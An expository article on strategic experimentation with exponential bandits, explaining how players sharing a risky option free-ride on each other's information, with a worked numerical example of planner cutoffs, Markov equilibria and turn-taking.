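# Strategic experimentation with a shared risky option: free-riding, punishment and incentives to keep learning

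## The model: a risky option of unknown quality shared by several players

In game theory, strategic experimentation involves several people or organisations who each choose repeatedly between an option whose value they know and one whose value they don't. The unknown option is equally good or bad for all of them, and each can see how the others fare with it. The usual examples are research and development, oil and gas exploration, new crops and new medicines.

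*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) uses the example of drug trials. Doctors know how often an established drug cures a disease. A new drug is either clearly better or hardly better than a placebo, and health authorities in several jurisdictions must each decide how many of their patients should get it. An authority that tries the new drug may be giving its patients something worse than what they had, but every authority that reads the results learns from them. Each would therefore like a neighbour to go first, so that it can adopt the drug at once if it works and spare its own patients if it fails. If all the authorities wait, none of them learns whether the new drug is better.

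Oil companies around an undrilled area face much the same choice, since each can drill a well now or wait and perhaps learn from a competitor's well. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* fits a model of this choice to offshore drilling data.

### Where the model comes from

The game builds on an older problem that statisticians call the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, does not know how well each one pays, and can find out only by playing. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, trace the problem to Thompson in 1933 and Robbins in 1952, and its first use in economics to Michael Rothschild in 1974. Rothschild studied a firm that did not know the demand for its product and could learn about it only from its sales at the prices it tried. He found that even a firm that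 experiments optimally may never learn the true demand. It can have a run of bad luck with the better price, stop using it, and so never see the evidence that it was better.

Rothschild's firm had nobody to learn from. In *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) studied oil firms that learn from one another's wells but also hold private information about the site. They found too little drilling where firms thought a large pool of oil unlikely, and too much where firms thought it likely. Bolton and Harris (1999) introduced the general many-player problem in *Strategic Experimentation*, where every player has the same two-armed bandit and can watch the others. Information is then a public good that benefits everyone, whoever produces it, so players are tempted to let others experiment. But Bolton and Harris also found that the prospect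 of others experimenting later encourages players to experiment. Most later work keeps their set-up and changes how information arrives.

### Players, arms and payoffs

Each of N players has a safe arm, which pays a known amount s per unit of time, and a risky arm, which is either good or bad. Chance determines the quality of the risky arm once, at the start, and it is the same for every player. A good risky arm pays m1 per unit of time on average and a bad one pays m0, with m0 < s < m1. A player who knew the quality would therefore choose the risky arm if it were good and the safe arm if it were bad.

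Nobody does know it. The players start with a common prior, a probability p that the risky arm is good, and revise it as results come in. Three assumptions do most of the work from here on:

- Everyone sees what everyone else does and what they earn from it, so the players always hold the same belief p. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, drop this assumption, and the game changes a good deal.
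- Given the quality of the arm, one player's luck is independent of another's. Two players who try the risky arm for a minute each therefore learn as much as one player who tries it for two minutes.
- A player's payoff depends on his own choice of arm and on the arm's quality, and on nothing that the others do.

Players discount the future at rate r, which means that a payoff t seconds away counts for exp(−rt) of its face value. Write k = 1 when a player uses the risky arm and k = 0 when he uses the safe one, and write m for whichever of m1 and m0 is the true average. He then wants to maximise the expected value of

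∫ r·exp(−rt)·[(1 − k)s + k·m] dt, taken from time 0 to infinity.

The r in front is a convenience. It turns the total into an average per unit of time, so that a player who stays on the safe arm for ever gets exactly s. (Keller and colleagues also let a player split his time between the arms, as a health authority can split its patients. Then k can be any fraction between 0 and 1.)

At belief p the risky arm pays m(p) = p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0 on average. Using it has an opportunity cost of c(p) = s − m(p), the expected current income a player gives up. Experimenting means using the risky arm while its quality is unknown. When c(p) is negative, experimenting costs nothing and everyone does it. The problem is interesting at lower beliefs, where a player who experiments expects to earn less today in return for information that everyone shares.

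### Three ways for news to arrive

The model still needs an account of what the players see when they use the risky arm. The literature mostly uses three, and Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, fit them all into one formula. Over a short time dt a player on the risky arm earns

α dt + σ dZ + h dN.

The first term is a steady income. The second is continuous random noise of size σ (a Brownian motion). The third is a lump sum h that arrives at random moments, at rate λ1 if the arm is good and λ0 if it is bad. The steady income can also depend on quality (α1 if good, α0 if bad), so the average payoff per unit of time is m1 = α1 + λ1h for a good arm and m0 = α0 + λ0h for a bad one.

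In Bolton and Harris's case, any lump sums arrive equally often from good and bad arms, so the players learn only from the noisy income. A good arm earns slightly more per second, but the noise hides the difference over any short stretch. Beliefs constantly move up or down in tiny steps. How fast the players learn depends on the ratio (α1 − α0)²/σ², which compares the difference with the noise.

Keller and colleagues instead assume that players learn only from the lump sums, and set λ0 = 0. A bad arm then never pays a lump sum, so a single lump sum on any player's arm is conclusive news that the arm is good. In the drug example, a bad drug cures nobody, so the first cured patient proves that the drug is good.

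Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, allow a bad arm to pay lump sums as well, only less often (λ1 > λ0 > 0). A success is then good news without being proof. The belief jumps from p to

j(p) = λ1p / [λ1p + λ0(1 − p)],

which is the same as multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by λ1/λ0. If a good arm pays five times as often as a bad one, a success lifts a belief of 0.2 to 0.56 and a belief of 0.5 to 0.83. Between successes the belief sinks. Keller and Rady have research in mind, where one crucial proof or one finished paper makes a project look better without guaranteeing the rest of it.

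In other models, the lump sums are losses instead of gains. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, point out that players then become more optimistic about the risky option as long as no loss occurs, and they keep experimenting until one does.

### How the belief falls while nothing happens

The conclusive case is the easiest to compute. Suppose that K players are using the risky arm and the current belief is p. If the arm is good, the chance that none of them has a success in the next instant dt is 1 − Kλ1dt. If it is bad, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief after an instant without success:

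p + dp = p(1 − Kλ1dt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλ1dt)].

The denominator is the overall chance of seeing no success. Subtract p from both sides, drop the terms in dt², and what remains is

dp = −Kλ1p(1 − p)dt.

So the belief falls until a success arrives, fastest when the players are most uncertain (p = 0.5) and hardly at all when they are nearly sure either way. In each instant there is also a chance Kλ1p·dt of a success, which would raise the belief by 1 − p. This expected rise exactly offsets the fall, so the belief stays constant on average, as a correctly computed probability should.

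It is often handier to work with odds. If the players have together spent A seconds on the risky arm without a success, then

odds now = odds at the start × exp(−λ1A).

Only the total A matters. It makes no difference to the belief who did the experimenting, or how quickly.

The running example uses the parameters of Hoelzemann and Klein's laboratory experiment. The safe arm pays s = 10 per second. A good risky arm pays a lump sum of h = 2500 once every 100 seconds on average (λ1 = 1/100), and a bad one pays nothing (λ0 = 0), so the expected payoffs per second are m1 = 25 and m0 = 0. The prior probability that the risky arm is good is 0.5. The discount rate is r = 1/120 per second. Hoelzemann and Klein implemented it by ending the game at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average, which gives players the same reason to prefer early payoffs as discounting would.

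At the start the risky arm pays 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 per second in expectation, more than the safe arm, so everyone should use it. If no success comes, the position worsens like this:

| Total seconds on the risky arm, no success | Belief p | Opportunity cost c(p) per second | Clock time with 1, 2 or 3 players experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 41 | 0.40 | 0 | 41, 20 or 14 seconds |
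| 100 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 100, 50 or 33 seconds |
| 200 | 0.12 | 7.0 | 200, 100 or 67 seconds |

At a belief of 0.4, the two arms have the same expected payoff. A player who cares only about current income would stop there, but one who looks ahead continues for longer because a success would be valuable. A good arm has a 37% chance of paying nothing in its first 100 seconds of use, so players who stop after 100 seconds without a payoff will sometimes abandon a good arm, as Rothschild's firm could abandon the right price.

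### Players affect one another only through information

Suppose two players in the running example both believe that the risky arm is good with probability 0.3. Player 1 uses the risky arm and gives up 2.5 per second in expectation, while player 2 uses the safe arm and gives up nothing. Yet both hold the same belief a second later. If player 1 has a success, he keeps the 2,500, but both learn that the arm is good and can earn 25 per second instead of 10 for the rest of the game. With 120 seconds to go on average, that knowledge is worth 1,800 to each.

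This also limits how the players can reward or punish each other. No player can affect another's safe payoff or his luck on the risky arm, so, as Hoelzemann and Klein note, any reward or punishment has to consist of information. The others can experiment more, which gives a player more to learn from, or they can stop. In most games about cooperation, by contrast, players can reduce a cheat's income, as when the members of a cartel flood the market after one of them cuts his price. Here, even if the others stop for good, a player can still do whatever he would have done alone, and Hörner and colleagues use a lone player's payoff as a lower bound on what anyone can get in equilibrium.

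### What counts as an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing his own while the others keep theirs. The definitions in this literature differ mainly in what a strategy may depend on.

In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a player's action depends only on the current belief, not on how the players arrived at it. Two players may still follow different rules, so that one experiments at beliefs where the other does not.

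In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, players' actions can depend on the whole history, including who used which arm and when. Each player's strategy must be optimal after every possible history, including those the equilibrium strategies would never produce, given beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Players update their beliefs about the risky arm only from its results. They learn nothing about the arm from the mere fact that someone broke the agreed pattern, because that player knows nothing that the others don't.

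A *strongly symmetric equilibrium* is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which all players act alike after every history, including histories in which only one player has deviated. Any Markov perfect equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy is strongly symmetric.

In continuous time there is no next moment in which to respond to a deviation, and history-dependent strategies are hard to define. Hörner and colleagues therefore let players change arms only at fixed intervals of length Δ, and study what happens as Δ shrinks. The earlier papers on the three kinds of news use continuous-time models and restrict players to Markov strategies.

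In the running example, the belief is 0.3 after a total of about 85 seconds of fruitless experimenting. The players may have put in about 42 seconds each, or player 1 may have put in all 85 while player 2 stayed on the safe arm and collected 850. Under Markov strategies, each player must act the same way in both cases because the belief is the same. History-dependent strategies let the players treat the cases differently. For example, both could follow the rule "carry on if we have shared the work, and otherwise play safe for good". This rule is symmetric in the strong sense because player 1 stops too, although he did nothing wrong.

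That rule is not an equilibrium, however. Suppose player 2 has shirked and both players are now supposed to stop. If player 1 uses the risky arm for one more second, he gives up an expected 2.5 but has a 0.3% chance of learning something worth 1,800 to him, an expected gain of 5.4. He would therefore rather continue alone. Player 2 can work this out too, and so has no reason to believe that all experimenting will end.

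## How long to experiment: one player against the group

In the running example, a lone player with a belief of 0.3 should keep experimenting, but not forever. Each second without a success lowers his belief, so he would give up more expected payoff by experimenting for another second and would be less likely to succeed.

He should stop when the cost of another second on the risky arm equals its expected benefit. Each second costs c(p) = 10 − 25p. It brings a success with probability p/100, and a success is worth 1,800 to him, so the expected benefit is 18p. The two are equal at p = 10/43, or about 0.2326.

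This assumes he will stop experimenting after the current second unless he succeeds, which is correct at the cutoff because another failure would push his belief below it. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, find the lone player's cutoff in the same way, as the belief at which he is indifferent between playing safe for ever and experimenting one last time. At higher beliefs he would continue after a failure, so the full solution has to account for the possibility that he would have gained some of the benefit of a success a little later anyway.

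Now suppose there are two players. Each second on the risky arm still means giving up an expected 10 − 25p, and only the player using it bears that loss. But a success is worth 1,800 to each player, so the pair's expected benefit is 36p per second, and the pair should stop when p falls to 10/61, or 0.1639. For three players, the benefit is 54p and the cutoff is 10/79, or 0.1266.

At a belief of 0.2, for example, a second of experimenting costs 5. It is worth 7.2 to the pair but only 3.6 to the player who does it, so he would lose by experimenting even though the pair would gain.

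### The planner's problem

To find the full solution, imagine a planner who chooses for all N players and maximizes their average payoff. Let u(p) be the best average payoff per unit of time from belief p, and suppose K of the players use the risky arm for an instant dt.

During that instant, each of the K players gives up c(p) in expectation, so the average current payoff is s − (K/N)c(p). With probability Kλ1p·dt one of them has a success, and everyone's payoff rises from u(p) to m1. Otherwise the belief falls by Kλ1p(1 − p)dt, and the value falls by that amount times the slope u′(p). Keller and colleagues add these up, discount the future and rearrange to get the planner's Bellman equation, which states the value of a decision problem in terms of the best choice now and the value of what follows:

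u(p) = s + max K·[b(p) − c(p)/N], with K chosen from 0 to N, where

b(p) = λ1p·[m1 − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)] / r.

Here b(p), the expected benefit of one player's experiment, is the gain if a success comes less the fall in value if none does. The equation divides the cost by N but not the benefit. When one player in a group of five gives up 5 per second, the average payoff falls by only 1, but the information improves the prospects of all five, so it raises the average by the full b(p). A player who cares only about himself would compare b(p) with all of c(p).

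The equation is also linear in K, so if one player's experiment is worth the payoff the group gives up for it, everybody's is, and if it isn't, nobody should experiment. The planner therefore sets K = N or K = 0, except when exactly indifferent. Having one player gather the same evidence while the others collected the safe payoff would only delay the answer, because a player-second on the risky arm gives up the same expected payoff and yields the same evidence whoever supplies it.

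### Finding the cutoff

While all N players are on the risky arm, the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation with the solution

u(p) = m1p + C(1 − p)·[(1 − p)/p]^(r/(Nλ1)).

The first term is the expected payoff from using the risky arm forever. The second is the value of being able to quit. Two conditions determine the remaining unknowns, the constant C and the belief at which the planner should quit.

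The first condition, value matching, is that u(p) equals s at the cutoff. The belief falls continuously to the cutoff, so the player's expected payoff just before stopping must be almost the same as the payoff from stopping.

Value matching alone would allow any cutoff. The second condition, smooth pasting, identifies the best one by requiring the curve u(p) to have a slope of zero where it meets the flat line s. If the planner stopped too early, the curve would still be sloping at that point, and a little more experimenting would raise the payoff. If the planner stopped too late, the curve would dip below s before returning to it, so at some beliefs the players would expect to earn less than by playing safe.

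With u = s and u′ = 0, the benefit at the cutoff is simply λ1p(m1 − s)/r. Setting this equal to c(p)/N and solving for p gives Keller and colleagues' formula:

pN* = rs / [(r + Nλ1)(m1 − s) + rs].

In the running example (m1 − s)/r is the 1,800 from the start of this section, and the formula gives the same three cutoffs.

Smooth pasting works here because the belief drifts towards the cutoff while nothing happens. Keller and Rady (2015) show in *Breakdowns* that it fails when news is bad, as when an aircraft maker tries a new type of battery that may catch fire. The belief then rises as long as there is no accident. Just below the cutoff, a brief trial is worthless to the planner, who would go back to the old battery whether or not there was an accident. At the cutoff, the benefit must equal the cost, which is positive, so the benefit jumps there and the value curve has a kink.

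### More players or more patience

If we divide the top and bottom of the formula for pN* by N, the discount rate and the number of players appear only as r/N. A group of N players therefore stops at the same belief as one player who discounts the future at r/N. Two players gather evidence twice as fast as one, so they discount half as much for each piece of evidence. The pair in the running example stops at the same belief as a lone player whose game lasts 240 seconds on average instead of 120.

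Renault and colleagues get the same equivalence in a game where two players take turns to move. Their planner gives slightly less weight to the second mover's payoffs because they come half a round later. This planner faces the same problem as a single player who moves every half-round and has a discount factor of √δ per move instead of δ.

The cutoff rises towards the myopic cutoff p^m = s/m1 (0.4 in the running example) as r grows, and falls towards zero as r falls towards zero or N grows without limit. Hörner and Skrzypacz attribute the gap between the myopic cutoff and a lone player's to the option value of learning. A player who doesn't care about the future doesn't benefit from that option.

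A very patient player rarely abandons a good arm, and he spends only a small part of his total time finding out about a bad one. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that, in bandit problems with finitely many possible outcomes, an optimal player's expected payoff approaches what he would earn if he knew the best arm from the start as his patience grows. This holds whatever the truth about the arms, but the approach can be slow. In the running example, a player who knew the arm's quality would earn 17.5 per second on average. A lone player who doesn't know it expects 13.5 per second when the game lasts 120 seconds on average, and only 16.1 when it lasts 1,200.

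The planner follows the same kind of rule when news is inconclusive. Keller and Rady found it for lump sums that a bad arm also pays, and Hörner and colleagues for a payoff that mixes lump sums with continuous noise. In both cases all players use the risky arm above a cutoff and none below it, and the cutoff is

pN* = μ(s − m0) / [(μ + 1)(m1 − s) + μ(s − m0)].

The number μ depends on how news arrives, and it rises with r/N. For conclusive news it is r/(Nλ1), which gives back the earlier formula when m0 = 0. For inconclusive lump sums it is the positive solution of

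r/N + λ0 − μ(λ1 − λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ.

If a bad arm in the running example also paid 2,500, but only once every 500 seconds on average (m0 = 5), the myopic cutoff would be 0.25, a lone player's cutoff 0.157 and a pair's 0.120.

### Amount and intensity

Keller and colleagues separate two aspects of efficiency. The *intensity* of experimentation is K, the number of players on the risky arm at a given moment. The *amount* is the total time all players have spent on the risky arm, which is K added up over time.

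With conclusive news, the rule for the odds from the previous section gives the amount that players perform before giving up. If the belief starts at p0, and all experimenting stops at a cutoff pc, the amount without a success is

A = (1/λ1)·[ln((1 − pc)/pc) − ln((1 − p0)/p0)].

Efficiency requires both the right amount and the highest possible intensity until it is done.

For the running example, which starts from a belief of 0.5, the efficient plans are:

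| Players | Cutoff | Amount without a success (player-seconds) | Clock time (seconds) | Chance that a good arm pays nothing in that time | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2326 | 119 | 119 | 30% | 1,621.01 |
| 2 | 0.1639 | 163 | 81 | 20% | 1,714.81 |
| 3 | 0.1266 | 193 | 64 | 14% | 1,774.59 |

The payoffs are those of Hoelzemann and Klein, for a game that lasts 120 seconds on average. (They also print lower cutoffs for two and three players, which come from squaring the number of players in the formula. Their payoffs are consistent with the cutoffs given here.)

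A larger group experiments more in total, gives up after less time and is less likely to abandon a good arm. Each member experiments for 81 seconds in a pair and 64 in a trio, compared with 119 alone, so the efficient plan is not a heavy burden overall. It becomes difficult at the end, when the belief is between the group's cutoff and the lone player's, because a player then loses more than he gains from each further second of experimenting.

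The total amount of experimentation a group should do grows slowly with its size. Ten players should put in 297 player-seconds, about two and a half times as much as one player, and they would finish in about 30 seconds.

### What shared information is worth

These payoffs can be compared with several benchmarks. A player who never uses the risky arm earns 1,200 over the 120 seconds. One who stops at the myopic cutoff of 0.4 expects 1,500, as does one who always uses the risky arm, because at 0.4 the two arms are equally good for someone who will never switch again. A lone player who looks ahead expects 1,621. A player who knew the risky arm's quality from the start would expect 2,100, which is an upper limit on what cooperation can achieve.

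The *social value of shared information* is each player's expected payoff at the starting belief in an efficient group, VN*, minus his expected payoff alone, V1*. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, it is 93.80 per player in a pair and 153.58 per player in a trio. They interpret these figures as the size of the social dilemma.

Most of this value comes from finishing sooner and sharing the cost. Suppose two players pool their results but stop at the lone player's cutoff of 0.2326. They do the same 119 player-seconds of experimenting as one player would, but they finish in 60 seconds and each bears half the cost. Each player's expected payoff is 1,699, which is 78 more than from playing alone. Continuing to the efficient cutoff of 0.1639 adds only another 16.

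An equilibrium can then be judged by the share of this value that it captures:

share captured = (average payoff in the equilibrium − V1*) / (VN* − V1*).

A share of zero means the players do no better on average than they would alone, and a share of one means they do as well as the planner. A pair whose members expected 1,668 each would have a share of one half. Every equilibrium falls within this range, because V1* is the lower bound mentioned earlier and the planner's solution by definition gives the best average.

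The share of the value that players capture measures payoffs, so it can be high even when they stop much too soon. The pair that stops at a belief of 0.2326 captures 83% of the value while experimenting 27% less than it should. The share also depends on the starting belief. If the same two players began at 0.2, neither would experiment and they would capture none of the value. They would lose little, though, because even an efficient pair would expect only 1,212 each, against 1,200 from the safe arm.

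## Free-riding when players respond only to current beliefs

Suppose the two players in the running example agree to follow the planner's rule. Both will use the risky arm until one of them succeeds or the belief falls to 0.1639, which takes 81 seconds. If player 2 trusts player 1 to keep to this rule, he can do better for himself by experimenting for only 38 seconds, until the belief is 0.317, and then switching to the safe arm while player 1 does the remaining 86 seconds of experimenting alone. This raises player 2's expected payoff over the game from 1,715 to 1,764 and leaves player 1 with only 1,650.

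Player 1 might want to punish this, but a Markov strategy does not depend on who experimented. Hörner and colleagues attribute the familiar losses from free-riding to this restriction on strategies rather than to the bandit problem itself. Keller and colleagues impose the restriction in a model where one success proves the arm good, and show how large the losses are and how much players can reduce them by taking turns.

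### When a player will experiment

Take one player and let J be the number of others who are using the risky arm at the current belief. His value u(p), the average payoff per second that he expects from here on, satisfies a Bellman equation much like the planner's:

u(p) = s + J·b(p) + max k·[b(p) − c(p)], with k chosen from 0 to 1.

The benefit b(p) of one player's experiment has the same formula as before, with the player's own value in place of the group's. He receives this benefit J times from the others at no cost to himself, and once more, at a cost of c(p), if he experiments too. So he experiments if b(p) is greater than c(p), plays safe if it is smaller, and is indifferent if they are equal.

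This rule is awkward to apply because b(p) depends on the slope of the value function. Keller and colleagues turn it into a condition on the value alone. If b(p) = c(p), the last term of the equation is zero and u(p) = s + J·c(p). If b(p) is greater than c(p), the player gains more than c(p) from each of the J others and something from his own experiment as well, so u(p) is higher than that. And if b(p) is smaller and someone else is experimenting, u(p) is lower. A player therefore experiments when

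u(p) > s + J·c(p).

The threshold on the right rises with the number of others who experiment, which is the free-rider problem. It falls as the belief rises and reaches s at the myopic cutoff, where experimenting involves no loss of expected current payoff.

At a belief of 0.3 in the running example, each player's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. Here c(p) is 2.5, so if player 1 is experimenting, player 2 will experiment too only if player 2's value is above 12.5. The pair's average value is at most the planner's 11.07, and each player gets at least the 10.36 he would get alone, so neither can get more than 11.78. Player 2 therefore plays safe. If player 1 is playing safe, the threshold is only 10, so player 2 experiments.

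### Why no Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient

No equilibrium in which players respond only to current beliefs is efficient. Efficiency requires all N players to experiment at every belief above pN*. Each player then has the planner's value, which falls to s as the belief falls to pN*. But when the other N − 1 players are all experimenting, a player will join them only if his value is at least s + (N − 1)c(p), and c(p) is still well above zero at pN*. Just above pN*, therefore, each player's value is too low for him to join the others.

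At pN*, a player's own experiment is worth only 1/N of the payoff he gives up to run it. How much the players lose as a result depends on which of the infinitely many equilibria they are in.

### The symmetric equilibrium

Keller and colleagues prove that there is exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, in which all players follow the same rule. They use only the risky arm when the belief is above an upper cutoff and only the safe arm when it is below the lone player's cutoff p1*. At beliefs between the two cutoffs, they divide their time between the arms. At a belief of 0.3, for example, each player would rather switch to the safe arm if everyone used the risky arm, and to the risky arm if everyone used the safe arm.

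A player who divides his time must be indifferent between the arms, so b(p) = c(p) throughout the middle range. Written out, this is a differential equation for the value:

λ1p(1 − p)u′(p) + λ1p·u(p) = (r + λ1)m1p − rs.

At p1* the value must equal s and its slope must be zero. The solution is

u(p) = s + (rs/λ1)·[(p − p1*)/p1* − (1 − p)·ln(odds at p / odds at p1*)].

The threshold condition then gives the share of his time that each player spends on the risky arm. Indifference requires u(p) = s + J·c(p), and since the N − 1 others each spend a share k(p) there, J = (N − 1)k(p). So

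k(p) = [u(p) − s] / [(N − 1)c(p)].

For a pair in the running example, k(p) reaches 1 at a belief of 0.354. Both players use the risky arm full time for the first 30 seconds, then cut back quickly. Each spends 45% of his time on it at a belief of 0.33, 16% at 0.30, 4% at 0.27 and less than 1% at 0.25. As they use it less, the belief falls more slowly, and it approaches p1* without ever reaching it. The belief takes about 65 seconds to reach 0.30 and more than seven minutes to reach 0.25, in a game that lasts two minutes on average. An efficient pair passes 0.25 after 55 seconds.

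The formula for u(p) does not include N, the number of players. In the middle range, a player is no better off with ten partners than with one, because the value that makes him indifferent is the same and extra partners lead everyone to experiment less. Total experimentation also falls as players are added. At a belief of 0.3, a lone player would use the risky arm all the time, while two players together do 0.32 seconds of experimenting per second and three do 0.24.

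Experimentation also ends at p1*, the belief at which a lone player would stop, whatever the number of players N. In the running example, players without a success therefore experiment for at most 119 player-seconds in total, when a pair should do 163 and a trio 193. Nobody goes on longer than he would alone, because a player learns everything from the first success and gains nothing from what the others do afterwards. This rules out what Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect, in which a pioneer keeps experimenting in the hope that a success will bring the others back to the risky arm and that he will then learn from them.

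We can find what the players expect to earn at the start of the game by joining the two parts of the value function. At a belief of 0.354, the formula above gives a pair of players 11.16 per second. At higher beliefs both players use the risky arm full time, so the value follows the planner's formula from the previous section, with N = 2 and the constant C set to 2.79 so that the two parts meet at 0.354.

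At the starting belief of 0.5, the value to each of two players is 13.89 per second, or 1,667 over the game. With three players, the upper cutoff is 0.371 and the value to each is 1,681 over the game. Two players capture 49% of the social value of shared information, and three capture 39%.

Most of the pair's loss comes from delay. Two players who did the same 119 player-seconds at full speed would capture 83%, so slowness loses them 34 percentage points and stopping too soon loses them 17. Larger groups capture an even smaller share. However many players join, each expects less than 1,706 in the symmetric equilibrium, while the efficient payoff rises towards 2,100, the expected payoff of a player who knows the quality of the arm from the start.

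### Pioneers and free-riders

The best response to a partner who experiments is often to play safe, so it seems natural for one player to experiment while the other watches. Keller and colleagues study equilibria of this kind, in which each player uses only one arm at any given belief. They call them simple equilibria.

The simplest arrangement, in which each player has his own cutoff, is never an equilibrium because free-riding is too rewarding. Suppose player 2 stops early and player 1 carries on alone down to p1*, where both players have a value of s. Just above p1*, player 1 does all the experimenting, so his value rises slowly with the belief. Player 2 gets the same information without experimenting, so his value rises fast. At a belief of 0.334, player 2's value is 11.65, which is exactly the threshold s + c(p), while player 1's is only 10.74. Just above that belief, player 2's value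 exceeds the threshold, so he wants to experiment whatever player 1 does. Player 1's value is still below the threshold, so he prefers to let player 2 experiment alone. The roles must therefore swap at least once.

In the running example, the equilibrium with a single swap goes as follows if no success comes:

- Both players experiment for 30 seconds, until the belief is 0.355.
- Player 1 then plays safe for 9 seconds while player 2 continues, until the belief is 0.334.
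- Player 2 stops for good, and player 1 experiments alone for 50 seconds, until the belief is 0.2326.

Player 1's expected payoff is 1,663 and player 2's is 1,714. Player 2 gets almost exactly what he would in an efficient pair, and player 1 gets slightly less than in the symmetric equilibrium. Their average of 1,688 captures 72% of the social value, compared with 49% in the symmetric equilibrium. The amount of experimentation is no greater, but learning is faster because one player experiments full time instead of two each putting in a few per cent.

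The amount of experimentation is the same in every simple equilibrium where players switch arms a finite number of times. In each of these equilibria, some player must be the last to experiment. He knows that nobody will experiment after him, so he faces the same problem as a lone player and stops at the same cutoff.

With more than two players, the number of players using the risky arm falls one at a time from N to one. In the most unequal equilibrium with three players, player 1 does all the experimenting in the last stretch. In return, he sits out part of the stretch before it, in which two of the three players experiment at any time.

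### Why fairer turns raise the total

The players can also swap roles more often. At any belief between 0.2326 and 0.334, each will experiment if the other doesn't, so they can divide that range into as many turns as they like. Keller and colleagues show that sharing the burden of experimentation more equally raises the sum of the players' payoffs, a gain that doesn't depend on valuing fairness for its own sake.

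When only one player experiments, the pair's average payoff doesn't depend on which one it is. But how they divide this work affects when both are willing to experiment at the same time, because both values must then be above the threshold s + c(p). If the split is unequal, the lower value doesn't reach the threshold until the belief is 0.355, whereas with an almost equal split both values reach it at about 0.346. The almost equal split therefore lets the players experiment together over a wider range of beliefs and complete the same 119 player-seconds of experimentation sooner.

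In the running example this gain is tiny. The pair finishes in 88 seconds instead of 90, and the average payoff rises from 1,688 to 1,690. Taking turns mainly changes how the payoff is divided, with player 1 gaining 27 and player 2 losing 24. But both are better off by 23 than in the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and colleagues prove that some simple equilibrium is better for every player than the symmetric one at all beliefs where the symmetric one has players dividing their time, except those very close to p1*.

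### Turns without end

In all of these equilibria, experimentation stops at p1* because some player has to take the last turn. Keller and colleagues found that players can continue experimenting beyond p1* if there is no last turn.

Suppose the belief has fallen to about 0.2, where a second of experimenting costs a player 5 and is worth 3.6 to him. He loses 1.4 on each second of his own turn but gains 3.6 on each second of his partner's. He is therefore willing to take a turn if his partner's next one will be at least 39% as long (1.4/3.6). The partner makes the same calculation about the turn after that. A turn of one second can be followed by one of 0.39 seconds, then 0.15, then 0.06, and so on. These infinitely many turns take only 1.6 seconds in total, and each is worth taking because another always follows.

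The general construction uses a falling sequence of beliefs whose limit can be anywhere between the efficient cutoff pN* and p1*. The players take turns over the intervals between these beliefs. Keller and colleagues choose the intervals so that a player about to start a turn has a value of exactly s. This simplifies the algebra, but other choices would also work.

A player in this equilibrium can't gain by skipping his turn, even though players respond only to the current belief and not to who did what. If he skips it, no one is experimenting, so the belief stays where it is. His partner's turn begins only at a lower belief, so it never comes, and he loses all the free information he was waiting for. Keller and colleagues compare this with models of joint projects in which people make smaller and smaller contributions for as long as the others do. Those models need an explicit threat to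 stop contributing if someone defaults. No such threat is needed here, because a player who shirks keeps the belief from reaching the point where his partner would start.

The players can do almost the efficient amount of experimentation by setting the limit close to pN*, but they do it too slowly because only one of them works at a time below p1*. In the running example, the whole process would take a pair about 130 seconds, compared with 81 for an efficient pair.

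| Two players, running example | Player-seconds without a success | Clock time (seconds) | Average payoff | Share of social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 119 each | 119 | 1,621 | 0% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | approaches 119 | never finishes | 1,667 | 49% |
| One swap | 119 | 90 | 1,688 | 72% |
| Nearly equal turns | 119 | 88 | 1,690 | 74% |
| Endless turns, upper limit | almost 163 | about 130 | 1,703 | 87% |
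| Planner | 163 | 81 | 1,715 | 100% |

The figure for endless turns is an upper limit on what any simple equilibrium could give the pair, and it assumes that they share the burden equally throughout. It is also hard to take literally as a description of behaviour, because the turns must become arbitrarily short, which is impossible if players can change arms only at fixed intervals. Even the ordinary turn-taking equilibria require a lot of coordination, since the players have to agree on the beliefs at which they swap and on who goes last.

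### Players who differ

That last problem may be easier when the players differ. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) give two players different levels of skill. A good risky arm pays both the same lump sum but pays the more skilled player more often, as a multinational oil company might find oil faster than a small local firm drilling the same field.

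In every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game, the stronger player is the last to experiment, and he stops at the cutoff he would use alone. If the gap in skill is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both players use cutoffs, which is impossible when the players are identical. In that equilibrium, the weaker player stops first and resumes only if someone succeeds.

The threshold condition explains this. When the other player is experimenting, a player now joins in if

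u(p) > s + (other's success rate / own success rate) × own opportunity cost.

The stronger player gains less from watching a slow partner than from experimenting himself, so his threshold is lower than it would be against an equal, while the weaker player's is higher. With identical players, the free-rider's value always reaches the threshold first, which forces the roles to swap. If the gap in skill is large enough, the pioneer's value reaches the threshold first, even though he has done all the experimenting, and he prefers to continue when his partner joins in.

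In the running example, a small gap between the players is enough. If a good arm gives the stronger player a success every 100 seconds on average, a cutoff equilibrium exists once the weaker player's success rate is about 6% lower. If the weaker player averages a success every 111 seconds, he stops experimenting when the belief falls to 0.37, and the stronger player continues until it reaches 0.2326. Identical players cannot have a cutoff equilibrium, but that result looks fragile as a prediction about real firms, which are seldom so closely matched.

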